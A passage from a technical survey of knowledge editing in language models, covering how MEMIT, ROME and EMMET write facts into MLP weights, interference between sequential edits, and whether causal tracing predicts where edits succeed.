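MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and layers 6 to 10 of GPT-NeoX. Causal tracing had suggested that a range of MLP layers recalls facts jointly, and earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. Since every layer adds to the same running state, each can supply part of the change:

1. For each fact, a search like ROME's finds a vector δ to add to the running state at the last subject token, after the last edited layer. In GPT-J, δ can be at most three-quarters as long as the original state.
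2. The first of the six layers takes one-sixth of δ as its residual for that fact, and the batch formula writes these residuals for all the facts together.
3. This changes the keys in later layers, so MEMIT runs the model again. The next layer takes one-fifth of what is still missing, the one after that takes a quarter, and so on. The last layer takes everything that remains.

This division assumes that a vector added at an early layer reaches the last edited layer roughly unchanged. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* with 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the change at each layer and the shift it caused at layer 8. It was 0.72 for layer 7 but only 0.34 for layer 4. The early layers' contributions therefore point only partly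 in the intended direction when they reach layer 8, though the later layers can make up the difference. Liu and colleagues expect this mismatch to limit how many layers the method can use.

In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues instead edited the layers in order and searched for a separate target at each one. In GPT-J the search took an average of 10.5 steps at the first layer, 1.7 at the second and 0.1 at the third, so editing the first two layers was almost always enough. They then edited only the first and last layers of the range, each with its own target. This raised MEMIT's efficacy from 65.7% to 99.6% when they wrote 2,000 facts to Llama-3-8B in successive batches of 100. The even split is therefore a way to save computation, and its success doesn't show that models store facts in equal parts across these layers.

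The choice of region matters more. Meng and colleagues found that editing attention or late MLP layers worked considerably worse than editing the traced range.

### Ten thousand facts at once

Meng and colleagues inserted between 1 and 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J and compared MEMIT with other editors. ROME, which they applied to one fact after another, worked well up to 10 facts but was getting worse by 32. MEND declined rapidly by 6 facts and had lost all its efficacy before 1,000. The results for 10,000 facts, under CounterFact's lenient scoring, were:

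| Model and editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, repeated | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

ROME's scores are what picking at random between the old and new objects would produce. Fine-tuning stored the new facts but made the model's text so repetitive that its fluency score fell from 622 to 294, whereas with MEMIT it was 620. MEMIT lowered specificity by about 10 points, so some of the change reached neighbouring subjects. Under zsRE's stricter scoring, MEMIT succeeded on 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of paraphrases after 10,000 edits to GPT-J, compared with 21.0% and 19.6% for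 repeated ROME.

MEMIT behaved much as a least-squares memory with spare capacity should. ROME's collapse isn't evidence against the linear view, because ROME's update is designed to preserve the outputs for ordinary text but not the facts it has just written. ROME also edits only one layer, while MEMIT edits six. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that MEMIT also breaks down when it writes facts one at a time, although a batch of 10,000 still works.

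Meng and colleagues also tested whether MEMIT's performance depends on the variety of facts in a batch. They mixed facts from two relations, such as people's citizenship and countries' official languages, in batches of up to 700. The scores were close to the average of those for each relation edited alone, whether the subjects and objects were of similar or different types. This is also consistent with a memory that corrects for overlap between keys, at least while it is well below capacity.

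### Requiring exact values for a whole batch

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* asks whether a batch can keep ROME's exactness. Its editor, EMMET, looks for the weights that disturb the old outputs least among all those that return every new value exactly. The solution is

Δ = R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹

The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for each new fact, and its entries measure the overlaps between the new keys after correction by C. With only one fact, the matrix is a single number, the denominator in ROME's formula, so ROME is EMMET with a batch size of one.

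GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, so 10,000 of them can't all be linearly independent, as exact recall of arbitrary values requires. Smaller batches also cause trouble, because nearly dependent keys make the inverse numerically unstable. The EMMET experiments therefore added a small number, α = 0.1, to each diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. A matrix identity that appears in "Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit" shows the effect:

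R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁ + αI)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹ = RK₁ᵀ(αC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The right-hand side is MEMIT's formula with α in place of λ, so the stabilized EMMET is MEMIT with a different weight on old knowledge, and it no longer guarantees exact values. As λ shrinks towards zero, MEMIT's formula approaches ROME and exact EMMET. If the old keys leave some directions unused, a very large λ confines the change to those directions, which is the idea behind null-space projection.

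*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* compares EMMET and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, in batches of 4 to 10,000 facts. Their scores were almost identical, and they did similar damage to Llama-2-7B's performance on other language tasks. The identity implies that the two editors should behave alike once their weights match. The paper gives a different explanation, which is that each key is an average over several contexts, so hitting the target exactly for that average may bring little benefit. The identity also explains why EMMET needed a heavier weight on old knowledge to reach the same peak score. With α at 0.1, EMMET's weight has to be ten times MEMIT's to give the same update.

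Single-layer tests are more informative about memory because they show how many facts one matrix can store. MEMIT successfully wrote batches of up to 256 facts in Llama-2-7B, 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J. For larger batches, editing several layers worked better, except in Llama-2-7B. Key length doesn't explain the order of these limits, since Llama-2-7B had the lowest limit but has longer keys than GPT-2 XL (11,008 entries versus 6,400). The experiments used settings from earlier work, so tuning may account for part of the difference between models.

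### When one key needs two values

The linear view also predicts that MEMIT will fail when it writes two facts about the same subject in one step. "John Smith plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" have practically the same key but different target values. A matrix can't return two outputs for one input, so the least-squares solution pulls the output toward the average of the two values.

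Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested this with two sets of 100 facts. Both sets had the same relations and objects, but in one every fact was about John Smith and in the other each fact had a different subject. With different subjects, batch size hardly affected efficacy. With John Smith, efficacy dropped sharply at a batch of two and was below 50% at ten. When all 100 facts were edited together in GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy was 100% with different subjects and 27% with John Smith. Fine-tuning scored 47% with different subjects and 52% with John Smith, so a shared subject does not reduce efficacy for every editing method.

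Any matrix would have this limitation, whether or not it stored facts before the edit, so the remedy is more informative. Dong and colleagues searched for one value to produce all the new answers about a subject, instead of a separate value for each. This kept efficacy above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's had fallen to around 50%. With 100 facts about John Smith, however, it reached only 51% in GPT-J and 71% in Llama-3-8B. Later layers can therefore extract several facts from one vector, as they would have to if a value holds a subject's properties together.

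### How much depends on the values

Most of MEMIT's computation goes into finding the values. Of the 7.4 hours it needed for 10,000 edits to GPT-J, finding the values by gradient descent took 6.5 and updating the matrices took 0.9. The memory model doesn't specify what the values should be, although they strongly affect how many facts fit.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into six newer models and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top answer. They also put a few unrelated words before each prompt. The table gives efficacy in per cent and the number of entries in each model's keys, taken from the model's published configuration.

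| Model | Entries in a key | MEMIT | EAMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 11,008 | 25.0 | 89.1 |
| Deepseek-7B | 11,008 | 62.1 | 89.7 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13,824 | 48.0 | 92.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 14,336 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 18,176 | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18,944 | 90.1 | 90.5 |

EAMET wrote the same number of facts as MEMIT into the three models where MEMIT did worst, with about 90% efficacy, mainly by changing how it searches for the values. Those models have the shortest keys, so MEMIT's results alone might suggest that their matrices were full. Dai and colleagues start from the fact that the edited matrix returns a weighted mixture of all the residuals for each new key. Ideally, a fact's own residual has a weight of one and the others have zero. EAMET looks for values that give similar residuals to facts with similar keys, so when another fact's residual is mixed in, it is close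 to the right one. The number of facts that a linear memory can hold in practice therefore depends on how well the values match the keys, as well as on the number of dimensions.

The values also don't have to be exact. With 15,000 facts, more than the number of entries in a LLaMA3-8B key, MEMIT still made the new object the top answer in 87.6% of cases. No single matrix could return 15,000 arbitrary values exactly from keys of that length, but MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers, and the later layers can evidently produce the right answer from approximate values.

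Other settings of the search matter too. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a baseline by adjusting only a few hyperparameters. It outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a version of MEMIT with constraints designed to counter overfitting. They argue that optimization details can override the assumptions about memory behind an editor's design. If so, two editors that assume different things about how models store facts may score differently because of how each was tuned.

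## The view that the memory is linear but crowded

MEMIT can write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one step, but ROME's scores fall to chance when it writes the same facts one after another. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, argue that an overfull linear memory should fail this way. On their account, the down-projection is a linear store that holds more facts than it has dimensions. The keys can't all be perpendicular, so each edit slightly changes the outputs for other keys. A few of these changes do no visible harm, but they add up until the model loses both its original facts and the earlier edits.

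### What a series of edits does to other facts

A single ROME edit changes the output for any other key by p times the residual, where p is the whitened overlap. Hu and colleagues extended this to a series of edits. Let k₁, k₂, … be the keys of the edits in order, W₀ the original matrix, and Wᵢ the matrix after edit i. ROME uses the same C throughout, so after n edits the matrix is

W_n = W₀ + Λ₁(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ + Λ₂(C⁻¹k₂)ᵀ + … + Λ_n(C⁻¹k_n)ᵀ

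Now take a fact j that nobody has edited, with key k_j. Multiplying this matrix by k_j and subtracting the original output, W₀k_j, leaves the total interference:

change for fact j = the sum, over all edits i, of p(kᵢ, k_j)·rᵢ

Here rᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ is the residual of edit i.

If fact j is itself one of the edits, the sum includes only later edits, because ROME made the output for k_j exactly right at step j.

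Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is C⁻¹, whitens the keys, meaning that it gives them the same average squared size in every direction. The numerator of the overlap p, kᵢᵀC⁻¹k_j, is the dot product of the two whitened keys, and the denominator, kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ, is the squared length of the edited fact's whitened key. Editing one fact therefore leaves another fact's output unchanged exactly when their whitened keys are perpendicular.

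If all the whitened keys were perpendicular, a model could take any number of edits without losing anything, but if they overlap, the damage from each edit accumulates. Facts edited early should then be damaged more than facts edited late, since more edits come after them, and the most recent edit should always be intact.

Hu and colleagues' further claim that interference grows linearly and eventually tends to infinity doesn't follow from the formula. Its terms are vectors, and overlaps can be negative, so the terms can partly cancel. Suppose that 1,000 edits have residuals of length 1 and that each overlaps with a given fact by 0.02 or −0.02. The fact's output moves by 20 if all the terms point the same way, but by only about 0.6 if they point in random directions.

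The evidence on cancellation is mixed. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that successive edits to models that handle images as well as text mostly pushed in similar directions, especially late in a series. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that about 99% of ROME edits still worked after 100 sequential edits to a diffusion language model. Generalization and specificity fell most within the first ten edits, then levelled off or partly recovered, so the damage doesn't seem to accumulate steadily.

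### Three keys in two dimensions

The two-dimensional memory from earlier shows how crowding produces interference. When it holds only the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the whitened keys are perpendicular, and editing the second fact leaves the first alone. Suppose it also holds a third key, (0.8, 0.6), which lies between them. The key covariance C now has the rows (2, 0.96) and (0.96, 1), and the direction of an edit to the second key is

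C⁻¹k₂ ≈ (−0.156, 0.950)

The dot products of this direction with the three keys are −0.156, 0.666 and 0.445. Dividing each by 0.666, the value for the second key, gives the share of the edit that reaches each key: −0.23, 1 and 0.67. If the edit adds (1, 0) to the second key's output, it also changes the third key's output by (0.67, 0) and the first key's by (−0.23, 0).

The correction by C still helps, since without it the shares would be 0.6 and 0.96. Whitening widens the angle between the second and third keys from 16° to 31°, and between the first and second from 53° to 101°. But no transformation can make all three keys perpendicular to each other in two dimensions.

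The table gives p for every pair.

| | Effect on first key | Effect on second key | Effect on third key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the first key | 1 | −0.17 | 0.22 |
| Editing the second key | −0.23 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Editing the third key | 0.51 | 1.09 | 1 |

The overlaps are not symmetric, because each depends on the whitened length of the edited key. They can also exceed 1. For example, editing the third key changes the second key's output more than the third key's.

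The changes from successive edits add up, and they can partly cancel. If ROME edits the second fact and then the third, with the same residual each time, the first key's output moves by −0.23 + 0.51 = 0.28 of that residual. The second fact is exact after its own edit, but the third fact's edit then puts its output off by 1.09 of the residual. The third fact, edited last, is exact.

### How much the keys of real models overlap

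Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 CounterFact facts that all their models completed correctly. They did this at every layer of 11 models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia (a family of research models), GPT-J, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. As in ROME, they read each key at the last subject token and estimated C from Wikipedia. The shape of the distribution of p had stabilized before they reached 128 facts.

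Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most values were close to zero, but a few pairs overlapped strongly. To compare models, Hu and colleagues used kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and rare extreme values. They took high kurtosis as a sign of weak superposition. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. The Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than some much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, which fits MEMIT's low limit for a single matrix of Llama-2-7B.

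Whitening by itself produces much of the peak at zero, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that models would store facts in perpendicular directions if they had enough room. If C is the average of kkᵀ over some collection of keys, then the average of p² over that collection is exactly 1/q, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k for the edited key k. This holds whatever the keys represent. Since the average q is the number of entries in a key, a typical overlap is about 0.018 in GPT-2 Small, whose keys have 3,072 entries, and 0.008 in GPT-J. Larger models would therefore have smaller typical overlaps just because their keys are longer.

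Kurtosis has another drawback as a measure of crowding. Doubling every overlap would double the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged, while a few pairs with overlaps near 1 can raise it greatly. The tails are more informative about what the models store, so it matters which pairs are in them.

The best-known example is a pair of Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first MLP layer (layer 0), their overlap was at least 0.95 for an edit to one or the other in all three GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Small, for example, it was 0.98 for an edit to Mayakovsky and 0.87 for an edit to Bukovsky. In GPT-J it was 1.00 for both. Hu and colleagues infer that changing one writer's native language to French in this layer would also change the other's, but they don't report making such an edit.

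The paper explains the strongest overlaps as cases of closely related knowledge. However, the names in these pairs also end alike, and the keys come from the last token of each name. Pierre Trabaud overlaps with Patrick Rambaud, Nikolay Nekrasov with Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP layer in parallel, and information about position enters only through attention, so the key in its first MLP layer depends on the current token alone. Two names with the same last token must have identical keys there, whatever the model knows about them. Seven pairs had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, including a pair of facts about the University of Washington. The next highest value was 0.13, between Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000.

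The extreme cases at layer 0 are therefore better evidence of shared spelling than of a crowded store of facts. MEMIT edits later layers, where keys can reflect the whole name. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) found overlaps there that seem to depend on meaning. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys in Llama-2 close to those of CounterFact subjects, excluding matches that shared a token with the subject. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about basketball ending in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was one ending in "The Toyota Celica".

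### Whether overlap predicts which facts break

Hu and colleagues also edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and tracked its confidence in a set of unrelated facts. Confidence fell gradually until the model had forgotten them. The experiment confirms that damage builds up, but it doesn't compare the damage to each fact with how much that fact overlaps with the edited ones.

For the matrix alone, the algebra guarantees that each output moves by p times the residual. *TANSAR* (2026) proves a similar result for memories built explicitly as sums of outer products, where deleting one item changes a neighbour's output in proportion to the overlap of their keys. In a language model, though, many later layers act on that output, and they may suppress or amplify a small change. To test the crowding explanation directly, researchers would have to compute p for many pairs of facts, edit one fact in each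 pair, and check whether the other breaks more often when p is large. Several studies have run similar tests, but with other measures of similarity.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this view in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. For each pair of facts, they took the model's running state at the last subject token, near the end of the layers thought to recall facts, and computed the cosine similarity of the two states before any edit. They then edited one fact and measured the damage to the other, using 1,000 pairs in each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B and five editing methods. The rank correlation between similarity and damage, where 1 would mean identical rankings, was 0.70 to 0.85 when they measured damage by the probability of the original answer and 0.80 to 0.92 when they used the model's whole output.

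These correlations are high, but there are reasons to think they overstate the link:

- Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of effects under one of the editors, which tends to produce a higher correlation than random pairs would.
- Their layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama-3-8B, where the main results for the whole output give 0.80 to 0.88.
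- Very similar facts sometimes survived. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, but moving Denmark's capital to London hardly changed the probability of Stockholm.

Facts with a similarity below about 0.7 barely changed, and damage rose steeply above that. A simple linear memory has no such threshold, but these similarities are plain cosines between running states, not p. Most pairs had similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, which suggests that the states share a large common component. Whitening would remove much of that component, so a moderate cosine could correspond to almost no whitened overlap. Baser and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

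*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* compares the keys themselves, though again with plain cosine. It divides edits to GPT-J into thirds by how close the edited key was to the keys of facts that should stay fixed. With five editing methods, more of those facts broke when the keys were closer. How tightly the fixed facts' keys clustered together was an even clearer predictor, though this clustering doesn't appear in the interference formula.

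Another approach is to compare gradients. A linear layer's gradient for one token is the outer product of an error signal and the key, so the similarity of two gradients is the similarity of the keys multiplied by that of the error signals. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that edits spread more successfully to related facts, as the editor wants, when the gradients were similar. For unwanted changes, Baser and colleagues found that gradient similarity was a weaker predictor than their own measure, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.69.

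The pattern is clearer in a model with a purpose-built memory. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports that leakage there to other facts in the same part of the memory rose with the similarity of their hidden states, from about 5% for cosine similarities below 0.2 to 21% between 0.2 and 0.4 and 50% between 0.4 and 0.6.

Edits fail most reliably when their keys are almost identical. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to write two facts into GPT-J. When both facts were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit failed much more often than when the subjects differed. In longer series of edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET (a variant of MEMIT), the first edit scored much lower when it shared a subject with the last edit than when it didn't. This fits the prediction that later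 edits overwrite earlier ones when their keys overlap. But, as with the John Smith batches, any matrix would behave this way, so the result doesn't show whether the small overlaps between unrelated subjects matter.

The formula also predicts that an edit will fail on keys that overlap too little with the edited key, and Yan and colleagues tested this. They measured the whitened overlap between the key used for an edit and keys for the same subject in altered prompts. Adding a long unrelated passage before the prompt left overlaps between 0.2 and 0.9. Rephrasing the subject (e.g. "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia") or shuffling its tokens usually brought them below 0.4. ROME's edits to Llama-2-7B succeeded on 100% of the original prompts, 90% of those with a long passage, 61% with a rephrased subject and 13% with a shuffled one.

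They then changed the overlap deliberately by training a small added module to move the keys of different forms of a name towards the edited key, with whitened similarity as the training objective. Success on rephrased subjects rose from 61% to 88%, and from 63% to 76% for phrasings that the module hadn't trained on. This supports the claim that whitened overlap controls how far an edit reaches more strongly than a correlation would. However, the experiment concerns different names for one subject, so it doesn't show how much of the damage to other subjects comes from overlap.

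### Noise from wrongly activated edits

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, studied interference among the edits themselves. They wrote each edit as a product αβᵀ, where the vector β determines how strongly a key activates the edit and α is what the edit then adds to the output. When a model looks up an edited fact, the fact's key k should activate only the edit for that fact, but it also partly activates many others.

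For an edited fact e, Cao and colleagues define the noise as the squared length of what all the edits together add to its output, minus the squared length of what its own edit adds. Multiplying this out gives

noise = the sum, over all pairs of edits (i, j) except (e, e), of (k·βᵢ)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(k·βⱼ)

For ROME, k·βᵢ is exactly the whitened overlap p. According to the formula, the damage also depends on αᵢ·αⱼ, which is large when two edits push the output in similar directions. A table of overlaps doesn't include this quantity.

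GPT-2 XL was edited one fact at a time with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, an editor that confines its changes to directions in which ordinary keys have little component. Llama-3-8B was edited with AlphaEdit. As the edits accumulated, average noise rose and efficacy fell, dropping sharply once the noise passed a certain level. In GPT-2 XL, k·β for the wrong edits was much lower with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, and far more of AlphaEdit's edits were kept.

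This evidence is again about averages. Noise and failures both increase with the number of edits, so they would rise together even if something else caused the failures. The measure also counts edits made before fact e. An editor that computes its residual from the current weights already accounts for those, so in the interference formula only later edits can damage fact e.

Cao and colleagues ran a better test by changing the noise directly, with an editor called DeltaEdit. It keeps AlphaEdit's β, so the activations follow the same rule. But when earlier edits respond too strongly to a new key, DeltaEdit restricts the search for α to directions nearly perpendicular to what those edits add. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's top answer was correct after 3,000 sequential CounterFact edits.

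| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 25.7 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 85.9 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, DeltaEdit | 93.8 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 77.1 | 53.9 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DeltaEdit | 93.9 | 56.5 | 34.2 |

In Llama-3-8B, DeltaEdit reduced the noise substantially and kept many more edits, as the crowding view predicts. In GPT-2 XL, it reduced the noise only modestly but still raised efficacy by eight points, so total noise doesn't fully account for the failures. *O-Edit* (2024), which introduced an earlier method that also keeps edits perpendicular to one another, reported that shrinking the combined weight change was necessary but not sufficient for successful sequential editing, and that the overlap between edits also mattered.

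On zsRE, DeltaEdit barely beat AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B, with an efficacy of 94.9% against 94.5%. Cao and colleagues think this is because the answers in zsRE are less alike than those in CounterFact, so wrongly activated edits push in more varied directions. If they are right, the number of edits a linear memory can hold depends partly on which new facts it stores, even when the keys overlap equally.

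## The view that a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored

The key–value view and the crowded-memory view both treat the behaviour of edited models as evidence about the original weights. Some researchers reject this inference. They accept that rank-one edits often work, but argue that an edit could work just as well in a matrix that did not help store the fact.

### What the algebra guarantees

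ROME's update makes Ŵk\* = v\* for any matrix W and any nonzero key k\*. W could even consist entirely of zeros. Such a matrix returns zero for every key, so it holds no facts, but the update turns it into

Ŵ = v\*(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

which returns exactly v\* for k\*. That the matrix returns the new value is therefore certain before anyone runs an experiment.

The account of what W stored before the edit is no more informative. In practice, the old values V₀ in the derivations are whatever W returns for the old keys K₀, so V₀ = WK₀. Any matrix, even one filled with random numbers, perfectly fits pairs defined from its own outputs, so it would also count as storing them.

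Experiments still have to settle whether a suitable v\* exists, which the later layers determine, and whether the subject's key stays the same in different contexts, which the earlier layers and the up-projection determine. They also have to settle whether the edit spares other facts. The share of an edit that reaches other facts is the overlap p, which depends only on the keys and C.

The original weight matrix W affects the update only through the residual, which is the difference between the target value and the layer's current output for the subject's key. An edit could therefore score well on efficacy, generalization and specificity at a layer that never held the fact, as long as the keys there identify the subject and later layers can use the added vector. Not every location meets these conditions, since Meng and colleagues found that edits at the wrong token generalized poorly or changed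 related subjects. So good scores do show that a layer and token are suitable for writing a fact, but they don't show whether the model reads the fact from there.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Meng and colleagues supported their hypothesis by showing that, on average, causal tracing pointed to nearly the same layers where edits worked best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the match holds for individual facts. If a model stores the Space Needle's city at layer 6 and the Louvre's at layer 18, edits to the two facts should work best at different layers.

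They used GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. To trace each fact, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. The results varied widely. For many facts, restoration had its strongest effect outside the layers that MEMIT edits, for instance in the first three layers or in layers 16 to 20 (counting from one).

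They then used ROME to insert a false object at each of nine layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. It averaged 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work very slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

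Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how rarely ROME failed. If nearly every edit at layer 6 scores about 99%, tracing has little variation to predict, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the poor results at the last layer. Paraphrases are a better test because their scores vary more. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%, a slightly larger gain than on the easier test but still a small one.

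The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for traces at the last subject token only, and for a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise. To test whether the result could be explained by most facts being spread across every layer, Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added only 0.2 percentage points for these facts.

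### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Inserting a false fact is quite unlike tracing, which brings back a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit, to see whether traces would predict their success better:

- **Tracing reversal** trains the model to give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the true object.
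- **Fact amplification** raises the probability of the true object.
- **Fact forcing** adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trains the model to give the true object anyway.

The table shows what percentage of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained, and how many percentage points tracing added.

| Edit | ROME: layer | ROME: added by tracing | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: added by tracing |
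|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a false fact | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | 85.7 | <0.1 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 | <0.1 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 0.3 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

The 3.2-point gain from tracing for fact forcing was the largest for any combination of edit and method, including MEMIT and single-layer fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy subject, which only fact forcing shares with tracing. Even for this edit, they advise ignoring the trace and always choosing an early-to-middle layer. The result for erasure is the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored should help remove it.

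Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where a model's states carry information, whereas editing depends on where an intervention has the most effect, so they don't conclude that the traces are wrong. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this account, a change at one layer can outweigh what several others add, which is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If this account is right, a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

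Hase and colleagues add that their own explanation would be surprising. They cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so the layer at which information enters the running state should matter.

### What is left of the match

The regressions test whether a fact's own trace helps predict edit success once the layer is known. They treat each layer as a separate category, so they attribute any agreement between average traces and average edit success to the layer. The averages could therefore still match. ROME's original sweep found that some layers and tokens worked better than others, and Hase and colleagues credit tracing with helping to identify the last subject token.

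They also found that the best layer to edit depends on the metric. Editing later layers generally better preserved the model's overall description of the subject, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern for their other scores.

Unreliable traces could also explain part of the missing link. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. For the Space Needle, rewording moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, but if the traced layer depends so much on wording, a trace from a single prompt would predict edits poorly even if location mattered.

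In a recent comparison, Park and Jo also found that edits to their two diffusion language models succeeded over a wide range of layers and remained strong at the first token of the subject as well as the last.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers in Gemma3, using an editor that trains separate networks to produce the weight changes. Efficacy was 94.8% in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. Ordinary generalization scores were close, between 91.1% and 93.3%. Scores differed more on a finer-grained test of generalization, at 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3% respectively. This supports the reply that generalization is harder to obtain than efficacy and is better evidence of location, although choosing layers for each input still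 scored higher than tracing.

Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) traces six models, edits the group of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect in each, and interprets one trace as a sign of "highly localized factual storage". Average traces may well point to a good region for editing, but that doesn't establish that facts are stored there.

### The best possible edit at a random place

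A weak result at a layer may mean that the layer is unsuitable, or only that the editor found a poor edit there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, separated these possibilities by searching for the best edit at each location. Their edits are rank-one weight changes, like ROME's, but their experiments concern truthfulness and attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, rather than facts in MLP layers.

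They started by applying an existing method, inference-time intervention, to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and moved the outputs of these heads in the direction that separates true answers from false ones.

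This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Wang and Veitch repeated the intervention with 16 random heads, drawing a new set 16 times, and it was much less effective. By the usual standard, this difference would be good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

However, the same activations had served both to select the heads and to construct the edit, so the edit might simply have been a bad one for other heads. Wang and Veitch replaced it with an edit found by training. Each training example paired a true answer with a false one, and the objective favoured the true answer up to a set limit. If o is the joined output of all the heads in a layer, and W is now the matrix that writes this output into the running state, the edit adds the vector

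(a·o)Wb

Training sets the vectors a and b. The number a·o determines the strength of the edit, and b determines what it adds. Wang and Veitch confine an edit to certain heads by setting b to zero everywhere else.

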